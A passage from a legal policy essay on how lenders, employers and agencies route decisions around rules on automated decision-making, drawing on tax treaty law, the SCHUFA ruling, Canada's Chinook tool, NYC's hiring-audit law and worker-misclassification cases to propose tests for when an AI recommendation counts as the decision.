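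The lender's process works the same way, with a scoring model in place of the salesman and a credit officer in place of the manager. Article 5(5) is therefore the closest existing text to a rule on AI advice, since it applies to someone who has no formal power to decide and only prepares what another person signs. A tax inspector can compare the agent's drafts with the signed contracts, and doesn't have to prove what the manager was thinking or why the company chose the arrangement. Because the rule says "material", the company can't escape it by changing a date on each contract. The consequence is also modest, because the company may owe tax in another country but nobody has to be guilty of anything. It therefore matters less if the rule sometimes covers a manager who did her job properly.

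### An AI version of Article 5(5)

A drafter could adapt the article in one sentence:

> If an AI system habitually plays the principal role leading to decisions of one kind, and people routinely adopt its outputs without material modification, the system counts as having made those decisions, whoever signs them.

The ten-second lender falls under this clause because its model does all the analysis and its officers almost always adopt the result. It would therefore breach a policy that forbids software to decide alone. Under a law like the UK's, it would have to tell applicants that software made the decision and let them contest the result.

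Without the words "of one kind", an organization could use an average to hide that it routinely adopts one type of recommendation. Suppose the model recommends approving 7,000 applications and declining 3,000. Officers turn down 1,400 of the recommended approvals but confirm every recommended refusal. They have changed 14% of all recommendations, which doesn't look like routine adoption, but none of the refusals. Counting the refusals separately brings them under the clause. Article 5(5) doesn't need this wording because it covers only the contracts a company makes, not the customers it turns away.

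The harder case is an officer who reads each file for twenty minutes and still agrees with the model 99.8% of the time. The four tests treat her differently from her ten-second colleague, or fail to:

| Test | Main evidence | Ten-second officer | Careful officer who almost always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse (*Consumers' Research*) | Her formal authority | She decides | She decides |
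| Consideration (*Bywater*) | How she handles files and bad recommendations | The software decides | She decides |
| Habit (shadow directors) | Recommendations compared with results | The software counts as a decider | The software counts as a decider, alongside her |
| Adapted clause | The same comparison, and who did the analysis | The software decides | Depends on who played the principal role |

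Under the adapted clause, the careful officer's agreement rate satisfies the condition about routine adoption, so her case depends on the words "principal role". If she reaches the same answers on files where the lender hides the score, she has a good claim to that role. If she often reaches different answers alone and changes them once she sees the score, her claim is weaker. An officer who reads the file only to check the score for obvious mistakes is probably reviewing the software's decision rather than making her own, though reasonable regulators could disagree.

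The drafter should therefore say who has to prove what. In *Wood v Holden*, the taxpayers began with the burden of showing that Eulalia wasn't resident in the UK. Once they had produced their documents and witnesses, the burden of producing evidence passed to the tax authority, which had no positive evidence to offer. Regulators would often lack evidence too, because the lender holds the files. A fairer rule would require the regulator to show routine adoption from the lender's own records, and then require the lender to prove that its officers played the principal role. Colorado's draft presumption works similarly.

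Requiring changes to be "material" doesn't stop the lender from having officers reverse some recommendations at random, because turning an approval into a refusal is a material change. A high rate of changes therefore shouldn't exempt the lender from the clause unless there is evidence that the officers had reasons for them.

The adapted clause also omits the treaty's exception for independent businesses. A salesman who works for many unrelated companies may be running his own business, so it makes sense to tax him rather than treat him as part of each company. If an AI rule copied the exception, the lender could buy its scores from a vendor that serves fifty other lenders and argue that an independent business had played the principal role.

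## Moving the decision into a vendor, tool or setting outside the rule

A lender that buys its credit scores from an independent vendor has moved the decision that settles most applications outside the company. It could instead make that decision with software too simple to meet a law's definition of AI, such as a spreadsheet that adds up points. Its managers could also set a cutoff score in advance, leaving nothing to decide when an application arrives. Or the lender could claim an exemption, for example by describing its model as a tool for sorting documents. The applicant gets the same answer in each case, but the rule may no longer apply to the step that produced it.

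### A credit score as a decision

The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a loan to a German consumer, known as OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It wouldn't say which factors went into the score or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

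Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA didn't have to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender couldn't give her one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it is. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and the score rested solely on automated processing because software produced it.

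Whether the score also affected the person significantly enough depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice accepted this finding without testing it, because national courts establish the facts in such references. A credit bureau in another case could therefore try to show that the lenders using its scores often lend to people with low ones.

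The Court also warned that if the law treated the score as mere preparation and only the lender's refusal as a decision, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22". A software-generated score would settle most applications, but the rules on automated decisions would apply to neither the company that produced it nor the lender.

In *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. She says companies had previously assumed that such an employee kept them outside Article 22, even if the decision relied heavily on a score. The Court treated the score as a separate decision that no human took part in, so it didn't have to judge whether the employee's review was meaningful. Mike goes further and reads the ruling as requiring human reviewers to evaluate automated results properly. The European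 guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling support that requirement well, but the Court in *SCHUFA* left open whether the bank had also made an automated decision.

The invented lender could try to use that opening by building its own scoring model. The Court's argument about circumvention concerned three parties: a consumer, a bureau and a bank. A lender that calculates its own scores knows how they work and can explain them, so the gap that troubled the Wiesbaden court doesn't arise. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would apply equally to an in-house score. The lender could respond that its officer's click is part of the same decision as the score, but it would then have to show that the click was meaningful.

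### Duties for a company that can't grant the loan

The main criticism of *SCHUFA* is that a score's legal status depends on what the buyer does with it. Suppose two banks buy the same scores from a credit bureau. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, while the other reads such applicants' payslips and refuses 55. The bureau has probably made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, although it did the same work for both.

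In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that it is hard to apply. The bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score or why. Employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision, whatever its later use. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them to consumers for a reasonable fee.

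A uniform rule would be easier for bureaus to follow, but it would impose the full duties of Article 22 on scores that hardly matter. A bureau could calculate such a score only under one of the article's exceptions. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores. Another covers decisions authorized by law. German law regulates scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about relying on it, partly because it covers the use of scores and not their creation.

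Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bureau must also let people contest the result and get a human to intervene. A bureau employee can correct a debt recorded against the wrong person but can't approve the loan, and the lender could still refuse it after seeing the corrected score. If the applicant sent the lender a hospital letter explaining three months of lost income, the bureau employee normally wouldn't know about it. The duty to explain the score suits the bureau, since only the bureau knows the weights, but the lender is better placed to take on the duty to reconsider the refusal.

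The Court of Justice strengthened the duty to explain in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Mike reports that a company can't refuse all explanation by claiming a trade secret. It must explain the logic of the decision concisely and intelligibly, so that the person affected can contest it. A court or data protection authority must weigh any claim to secrecy against that person's rights. An earlier Swedish case suggests how much detail this might require. In 2022, the Swedish authority fined Klarna Bank, whose privacy notice listed types of data, such as contact and financial information, but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal.

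An applicant who learns that two missed payments in a year mean automatic refusal can check whether she missed two. But a company may withhold some details to protect its secrets, which makes it harder to find bias in the model. National courts also disagree about whether the duty to explain the logic extends beyond Article 22. Where it doesn't, a company that moves its decisions outside the article also avoids having to explain their logic.

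A customer profile that falls outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions is still subject to the rest of the GDPR. In 2021, Spain's data protection authority accepted that Caixabank's customer profiles weren't automated decisions, because employees used their own judgment on credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million for not properly telling customers about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent.

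### Canada's immigration spreadsheet

Public bodies can also use software that falls outside a definition of AI. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, built a tool called Chinook in Microsoft Excel to help officers process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes it as a more convenient way to display information from the department's main case system. According to the briefing, Chinook uses no AI, has no built-in decision algorithms and doesn't recommend outcomes, and officers make every decision. A 2020 study of overseas offices found that it raised efficiency by 18–30%.

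Besides showing files, Chinook lets officers enter keywords and risk indicators that alert colleagues to a trend or concern when they open an application. One module offers pre-written reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt to the applicant. Neither feature uses machine learning, but both could influence a decision.

It is unclear whether Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers Chinook. According to the briefing, the department's "advanced analytics and automation systems" follow the directive and operate separately from Chinook. This suggests the department considers Chinook outside the directive. But the department also planned an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Chinook after recommendations from a parliamentary committee. The February 2024 briefing still gives fall 2023 as the expected completion date.

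Applicants have challenged Chinook in Canada's Federal Court, mostly without success. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision and held that its reasonableness didn't depend on whether the officer had used AI. The department concludes from this, in its briefing, that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. Karas and Asadi (2026) read the case more narrowly in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. They say an applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error rather than object to it in general. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) failed because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important.

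Applicants do better when they attack the written reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the refusal of a study permit consisted largely of standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that officers may use standard phrases, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, also from 2023, the officer's reasons didn't properly address an applicant's fairly detailed explanation of her study plan and change of career. The judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gives the officer a shortened view of the file, though he didn't find that this had happened.

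*Mehrara* (2024) combined both kinds of challenge. An officer refused a study permit to a self-employed 38-year-old woman because the course didn't seem a logical step in her career. The court set the refusal aside because she had given detailed evidence of how the course fitted her work and business plans. But it rejected her argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the court considered this argument speculative. The applicants had estimated how little time the officer had for each file, using untested assumptions that the government disputed.

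The court also held that the department didn't have to produce the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet, because the applicant could win by comparing her evidence with the written reasons. In an earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), the department hadn't kept such spreadsheets, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, and the court left the issue open. The *Mehrara* judge warned that systematically deleting Chinook's material may not be good practice, especially if it includes risk indicators.

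None of these cases shows that Chinook decides applications, and it may well be the convenient display that the department describes. But the court's approach makes it hard to find out, because an applicant needs evidence of how the tool affected her case, and the best evidence may be in records that the department deletes and the court considers irrelevant. A test based on written reasons will also become less effective as tools get better at writing them. An officer could refuse an application she hasn't read and attach fluent reasons that mention the applicant's career plan. For this reason, Administrative Law Matters recommends that critics pursue access-to-information requests and new legislation instead of court cases.

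### Fixed points and cutoffs

The EU's AI Act also excludes simple software. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, an automated decision-making system falls under the Act only if it meets the definition of AI, which requires it to infer from its input how to produce an output. The lender might escape the Act by replacing its model with a fixed table: ten points for a steady job, minus twenty for a missed payment, and refusal below fifty. It could also use machine learning once to find the best point values, then switch the model off and keep the table.

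The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 22, doesn't depend on that definition. In 2019, Finland's data protection authority found that a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, had made automated decisions by rejecting applicants solely because of their age. Mike cites the case to show that Article 22 covers simple rules as well as machine learning. The authority noted that age alone doesn't show whether someone can or will repay a loan. It ordered the company to tell applicants how its rule worked and what it meant for them.

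This is difficult to reconcile with the ICO's view that a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself. People at Svea Ekonomi presumably chose the age limit too. One possible distinction is that Svea Ekonomi used the age limit to judge a person's creditworthiness, while a card rule only limits how customers can pay. A lender's minimum income requirement falls somewhere between the two. Named managers can answer for the requirement, but nobody considers an applicant's individual circumstances, such as being about to start a better job.

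A lender's managers may not have chosen the cutoff for refusing loans. Suppose a vendor sets its scoring software to refuse any applicant who scores below 620, and the lender never changes the setting. The vendor can say the lender was free to change it, and the lender can say it followed the vendor's expert advice. Neither would have a record of anyone deciding that 620 was the right cutoff for this lender's customers.

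### Employers that judge their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a yearly bias audit of a hiring tool if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight in its decisions. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives the output, so in practice it decides for itself whether the law applies. Two employers can therefore have different duties even if they use the same software on similar applicants.

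Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers had published a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

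The 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some employers may not have used such tools and others may have made their audits too hard for a student to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell an employer that follows the law from one that ignores it. The sample also favored firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

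The employers' replies are more revealing than the low number of audits. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. That employer adjusted to the law instead of avoiding it, though its applicants in other cities gained nothing. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

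Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes a critic, Schellmann, who says many employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement. That claim isn't enough under the city's rules, which cover a tool that outweighs every other factor even if a manager makes the final choice. But an employer that misreads the rules, or pretends to, is unlikely to face anyone who can check how much weight it gives the tool.

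An employer also has a reason to stay silent about a tool that performs badly. Audits compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and US regulators may suspect discrimination if one group's rate is less than 80% of another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many tools fall below it, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so a lawyer might advise a client to withhold a bad audit.

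The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

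All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review tested how well firms complied after accepting that the law covered them. It provided no information about firms that had exempted themselves. The city promised better reviews and complaint handling but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. The 2024 study says the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought the agency had that power. The second account seems more likely, because the city cited limited resources to defend its approach.

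### Disclaimers and marketing

Vendors have a similar chance to classify their systems out of the EU AI Act's rules, because a system's category depends on its provider's intended purpose. For example, a vendor's terms of service could forbid using its general text-analysis tool for recruitment, while its website shows a manager with a ranked list of job applicants.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, merely stating that customers may not use a system for high-risk purposes is "insufficient" if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning promotes those uses. If the provider presents a tool with many possible purposes as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk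 category must state clear limits in all its materials, including contracts, instructions and advertising.

An inspector can apply this rule by reading the vendor's documents, without proving what anyone privately intended. But a careful vendor can make every document consistent and still know that customers ignore the restriction. Those customers may take on a provider's duties, as may a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system.

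That seems fair when an employer deliberately buys a cheap text tool to rank applicants. But the employer may have to document a model it didn't build and can't inspect. *SCHUFA* created the opposite problem, since the bureau understands the score but can't grant the loan.

### Definitions, shared duties and registers

Lawmakers could close some of these routes by defining tools by what they do. After the New York study, Consumer Reports' *New Research* described the researchers' proposal that a law cover any tool that ranks job applicants, regardless of how it is built or how much weight an employer gives it. Under this kind of definition, an employer couldn't avoid the law by giving an AI score and an interview equal weight, and the lender couldn't avoid it by replacing its model with a table of points. Like any broad definition, it would also cover ordinary office work, so it works best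 when the law imposes only light duties.

A functional definition doesn't help if the law binds the wrong company. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors that hold the models and training data. Shared liability would let a regulator assign each duty to the company able to perform it. If a lender buys a credit score from a bureau, the bureau could explain the calculation and correct wrong data, while the lender could explain its cutoff and reconsider refusals. Each would also have to give the other the information it needs, such as how often the lender refuses people below a given score. That would largely answer the objection that a bureau can't know how its customers use its scores. Shared liability would also add costs for small vendors, and a city has little power over a vendor based elsewhere.

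Neither remedy helps a regulator decide which organizations to examine. A register could, if it listed the tools that organizations consider exempt and their reasons. The New York researchers found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers and couldn't tell why. If each had filed a short entry saying that it used no tool, or used one but gave equal weight to interviews, the city could have picked twenty of those entries at random and asked for the formulas. The researchers proposed only a central database of completed audits in a consistent format. That would save job seekers from searching dozens of web pages, but it would omit every employer that had decided the law didn't apply.

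Registers can miss tools because organizations usually fill them in themselves. New York City's annual list of algorithmic tools used by its agencies contained a record number in March 2026, but City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. An agency that doesn't consider a spreadsheet like Chinook algorithmic could leave it out. A register therefore also needs a functional definition that covers anything that scores, ranks, flags or drafts reasons about people, including a spreadsheet. An inspector who finds an unlisted tool on an officer's screen can then prove the omission without first working out how much the tool influenced anyone.

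## Changing the label: what worker misclassification cases show

An employer that registers its hiring software as "decision support" may have changed only the label. Employers have relabeled workers in the same way for much longer. Minimum wages, overtime pay and insurance against injuries at work generally cover employees but not independent contractors, who run their own businesses. A firm can therefore save money by what lawyers call misclassification, which is having its workers sign contracts that call them independent while they work as before.

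The facts of the Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) are typical. Dynamex, a courier company, treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it made them all contractors to save money. As contractors, they had to pay for their own vehicles, fuel and insurance. Drivers sued, claiming that they still did essentially the same work in the same way.

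### Weighing the whole relationship

The older approach to such disputes weighs many facts about the work. In the Supreme Court of California's *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), a cucumber grower had failed to insure 50 migrant harvesters. The head of each family had signed a preprinted form calling him a self-employed "Share Farmer". The families used their own tools, set their own hours and received half the proceeds, and the grower had no supervisor in the field. A lower court concluded that the harvesters were contractors.

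The Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the workers were employees. Courts traditionally ask whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job. They also consider whether the hirer can dismiss the worker at will, who supplies the tools, how much skill the job takes and whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business. The factors have no fixed weights, and a court has to consider them in light of the law's purpose. The name the parties give their relationship doesn't settle whether the worker is an employee.

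*Borello* is most useful for AI rules because it shows how a business can control work without supervising it. The grower ran everything from planting to sale. It could leave the harvesters unsupervised because picking cucumbers was "a job which can be done only one way", and the families earned more if they picked well. A lender can similarly get its credit officers to accept an AI system's score without ordering them to, by giving them two minutes for each file and requiring a manager's approval to disagree.

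In *Dynamex*, the Supreme Court of California objected to such many-factor tests for two reasons. Firms and workers can't tell in advance how a court will weigh the facts, and a firm can adjust working conditions until enough factors favor it. The case also shows how long such disputes can take. Its lead plaintiff, Charles Lee, drove for Dynamex for 15 days and sued in April 2005. Thirteen years later, the courts were still deciding which test applied and whether the drivers could sue as a group.

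The US federal test for minimum wage and overtime law also weighs several factors, and the government keeps changing how much each one counts. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced the latest version on 19 November. From 22 January 2027, two "core" factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, will normally count most. A similar rule from 2021 was replaced in 2024 by one that weighed six factors together, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). Mondaq's *DOL Announces Enforcement Position On Independent Contractor Rule* (2025) reports that government investigators stopped applying the 2024 rule in May 2025, although it remained in effect for private lawsuits.

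Under the 2024 rule, supervising workers through technology could be evidence of control. In one of the new rule's examples, a delivery platform tracks its couriers and closes the accounts of those who cancel too often, and neither practice counts as a sign of employment. A courier's position could therefore change even if his app and contract stayed the same. The new rule binds only the department's investigators, so courts may disagree with it, and it doesn't override state law. Though friendlier to business than the 2024 rule, the new rule still gives actual practice more weight than what a contract allows.

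### The ABC test

In *Dynamex*, the court replaced this weighing with a presumption for California's rules on wages, hours and breaks. A worker is an employee unless the hirer proves three things, known as the ABC test:

- A: The worker is free from the hirer's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

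A shop that calls a plumber to fix a leak can satisfy part B because plumbing isn't its business, but a clothing company that sends cloth and patterns to home seamstresses can't. Part C requires the worker to actually have a business of her own, so a contract that allows her to work for others isn't enough. The hirer loses if it fails any one part, and a judge can start with whichever part is easiest to decide.

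Part A also covers indirect control. The court cited a Vermont case about people who knitted children's clothes at home during hours they chose. The company still failed part A because it controlled what they made, and how, through its patterns. An organization could control a reviewer in much the same way through a screen with fixed fields and a preselected answer.

Because the test is so clear-cut, it also covers some people who really are independent. A cake decorator might have her own studio, six regular clients and complete control over her work. If one of those clients is a bakery that sells custom cakes, decorating is part of its usual business, so she is its employee under part B. California's legislature had to exempt many occupations when it wrote the test into a statute that took effect in 2020.

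A ride-hailing company has little chance of proving that driving is outside its usual business, and rewriting its contracts wouldn't change that. Uber, Lyft and other companies instead backed Proposition 22, a ballot measure that California voters approved in November 2020. It makes app-based drivers contractors if, among other conditions, the company doesn't set their hours and lets them decline rides and work for competitors. In return, drivers get some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. SB 947, the state's new law on automated dismissals, also excludes gig workers.

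Winning an exemption by public vote is more open than mislabeling employees, but it protects a company much more securely. Anyone who drafts a strict test for AI decisions should expect the industries it affects most to ask for similar exemptions.

### Setting the contract aside

British courts have focused on what happens in practice. In the UK Supreme Court's *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011), twenty people who cleaned cars at an auction site claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. Their 2007 contracts described them as contractors who could refuse work or send a substitute. One of them had worked there almost full time since 1991, and the tribunal judge strongly suspected that he had signed his contract without reading it. The company itself calculated and prepared the weekly invoices that the cleaners nominally sent it.

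Courts could already ignore a contract as a sham, but normally only if both parties had meant it to give a false impression. Workers who sign whatever they must to keep their jobs rarely have that intention. The court ruled for the cleaners, holding that an employment tribunal could look at what the parties had really agreed, taking their unequal bargaining power into account. It endorsed an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers" would insert substitution clauses that bore no relation to the real job.

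Uber argued that, under that ruling, a court could disregard a written contract only if it conflicted with practice, and that its drivers worked exactly as its documents described. Under those documents, drivers served passengers directly and Uber was only their booking agent. The 2021 judgment in *Uber v Aslam*, published by The National Archives, rejected the agency claim because there was no evidence that drivers had authorized Uber to make contracts for them.

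The court also rejected the wider argument. Parliament created the right to a minimum wage, so whether a driver has that right depends on whom Parliament meant to protect. Employment Cases Update's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) summarizes the ruling as holding that it is "wrong in principle" to start from the written agreements. The same reasoning would help against a lender whose manual requires an officer to open each file, view the score and click, and whose officers do exactly that. A regulator would still have to ask whether the limit was meant to cover such a process.

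A test of practical reality doesn't help when a firm changes one real feature of the work. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled against Deliveroo riders who wanted a union to bargain for them. The riders could send substitutes, and the body that heard the evidence had found this right genuine, although riders seldom used it. This is consistent with *Autoclenz*, where the same court accepted that a genuine right counts even if nobody exercises it. But a rider who has never sent a substitute may depend on Deliveroo for his income as much as an employee would.

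In *Personnel Contracting* (2022), Australia's highest court held that if the parties have put their whole agreement into a valid written contract, a worker's status depends on the rights and duties in that contract, not on how the parties later behave. The contract's label still didn't count, and the laborer in that case won because the terms gave the company control over his work, even though they called him self-employed. Two truck drivers who had worked for the same business for nearly forty years lost a companion case on the same day. Parliament then changed the law, and since August 2024 courts have had to consider the practical reality of the relationship, including how the parties perform the contract.

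### The EU's presumption for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to businesses that organize work through apps or websites and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If the facts indicate "direction and control", the law presumes employment and the platform has to disprove it. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include how the platform uses its automated systems, and that they matter whatever the contract calls the relationship. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

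That was also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. Eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, and France's labor minister had acknowledged that France would be late. When the deadline arrived, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Some countries already had their own presumptions, including Spain since 2021 and Belgium since 2023 (Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*).

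The EU presumption is weaker than the ABC test because someone first has to establish facts that indicate control. A courier may find this difficult if the control happens inside software he can't inspect. Earlier drafts of the directive listed specific indicators, but the final text leaves the conditions to member states, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticizes the directive for giving governments little more guidance than the duck test ("if it looks like a duck and quacks like a duck, it's a duck"). A platform could therefore face up to 27 national versions of the presumption and adjust its app to each.

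Poland's draft law also applies the presumption of employment to intermediaries, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). This would make it harder for a platform to avoid employing its couriers by having a subcontractor hire them.

### An ABC test for recommendations

A drafter could write a similar test for organizations that describe an AI system's output as a recommendation:

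> If an AI system recommends an outcome for a person, its output counts as the decision unless the organization proves that the reviewer (A) is free of pressure to agree, both under the organization's rules and in practice; (B) has and uses relevant information that does not come from the system; and (C) actually departs from the system's advice when that advice is wrong.

Parts A and C follow *Dynamex* closely. Part A covers unwritten pressure as well as formal rules, and part C requires evidence of what the reviewer does, so an unused right to disagree isn't enough. Part B of the original has no direct equivalent, because deciding on loans is always part of a lender's usual business. The adapted part B depends instead on whether the reviewer has any basis for her own judgment. Under the clause modeled on the tax treaty, by contrast, a regulator would first have to show that people routinely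 adopt the system's outputs.

The organization shouldn't be able to prove part A by having reviewers sign a form saying they feel no pressure. In *Dynamex*, the Supreme Court of California explained why workers can't waive their rights under wage law. Employers could use their bargaining power to get waivers, and workers who refused would lose jobs to those who agreed. A doctor who wants to keep her job might likewise sign the form even if she did feel pressure.

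Suppose a hospital's tool recommends each morning which patients to send home. A doctor examines each of those patients before signing the discharge papers. She satisfies part B, since she might learn at the bedside that a patient lives alone on the fourth floor and can't climb stairs. Over a year, two independent doctors review a sample of the tool's recommendations and find 60 that were wrong. She had stopped 51 of them, or 85%, which is good evidence for part C.

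If the hospital also ranks its doctors each month by how closely their patients' stays match the tool's predictions, it fails part A. The tool would then count as having made every discharge decision, including the 51 in which she overruled it. This seems wrong, because she resisted the pressure. But the hospital can easily change that result by abolishing the ranking, and a less confident colleague might not have resisted.

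Part C creates a harder problem when the tool is very accurate. A small ward might receive 300 recommendations a year, of which 1%, or three, are wrong. Three errors are too few to establish the doctor's catch rate, even if she stops them all, so the hospital could fail the test because its tool makes so few errors.

Courts have faced a similar difficulty with part C of the original test. In a Connecticut case cited in *Dynamex*, no evidence showed that a company's car-damage appraisers worked for anyone else. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't prove they lacked businesses of their own, since they had licenses, home offices and business cards and had looked for other clients. An AI rule could likewise accept other evidence when real errors are scarce, such as how well the doctor catches mistakes planted in simulated patient cases.

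The test can also miss a decision the tool makes by leaving a patient off the list. The doctor examines only the patients on the list. If the tool wrongly omits a man who is well enough to leave, he may stay three more days because nobody considered sending him home. The doctor had no recommendation to reject, so the hospital could pass all three parts of the test without anyone having reviewed his case. The drafter can prevent this by treating an omission from the list as a recommendation to keep the patient in hospital.

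Suppose a hiring tool picks ten finalists from 1,000 applicants and a manager interviews only those ten. Under the test, the tool counts as having rejected the other 990, because the employer can't prove part B for them.

The answer for the ten finalists is less satisfactory. The manager spends an hour with each one, has no target for agreeing with the tool and chooses the candidate it ranked fourth. She seems to have made the decision herself, but the employer may be unable to prove part C, because it would have to show that the tool's first choice was wrong. It will never know how well the rejected candidates would have done the job. For decisions without an agreed right answer, the drafter could replace part C with a requirement that the manager record her own ranking before she sees the tool's. The employer would then have to show that she relied on her own ranking when the two differed.

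Even correctly identifying who made a decision may not protect an applicant. Suppose the tool ranks a 58-year-old woman first, but the manager rejects her because he thinks she is too old for the job. He was free to disagree with the tool, met the applicant in person and made up his own mind, so a human made the decision. The applicant needs discrimination law, which applies whether a human or a tool decided.

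An organization could also stop claiming that a person decides. In *Dynamex*, the court pointed out that a business may let its workers set their own hours and still treat them as employees. Similarly, a hospital could keep its doctors' reviews while accepting that the tool counts as the decision-maker. It would then have to meet whatever duties apply to automated decisions, such as notifying patients, explaining the result and offering a second opinion. This wouldn't work if the law banned automated discharge altogether. Under such a ban, the careful doctor on the small ward couldn't send anyone home on the tool's recommendation until her hospital had proved that she would catch its mistakes.

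## Tax anti-avoidance doctrine as a model for a general backstop

An ABC test for recommendations and an aggregation rule for amounts each cover one way around a delegation limit, but an organization that finds a way nobody foresaw escapes both. Legislators have met this problem most often in tax, where advisers earn large fees for finding gaps. Courts and parliaments responded with general doctrines that apply whichever gap the taxpayer found, and a drafter could add a similar backstop to a limit on AI.

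### The right to pay less tax

The opposing principle comes from a 1935 House of Lords ruling in favor of the Duke of Westminster, who had paid his gardener and other staff partly through deeds that promised them regular sums. He could deduct such payments, but not wages, when he calculated his surtax. The staff did the same work as before and understood that they wouldn't claim their full wages on top of these payments. Lord Tomlin, one of the judges, wrote that "[e]very man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so that he owes less tax. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) still treats this principle as foundational, though never absolute.

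The invented lender could rely on the same principle. Its policy forbids software to decide alone, so it hired an officer to click. People should be able to tell from a rule what they may do, and officials shouldn't punish them for breaking an unwritten rule.

### Reading a law for its purpose

Courts can often stop avoidance by reading the law with its purpose in mind. *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a woman whose company held 1,000 shares in another company. If her company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it moved them to a new company, which issued all its shares to her. Within days, the new company dissolved and gave her the 1,000 shares, which she immediately sold. It never did any other business. US law didn't tax share transfers that were part of a corporate reorganization, and on paper this was one.

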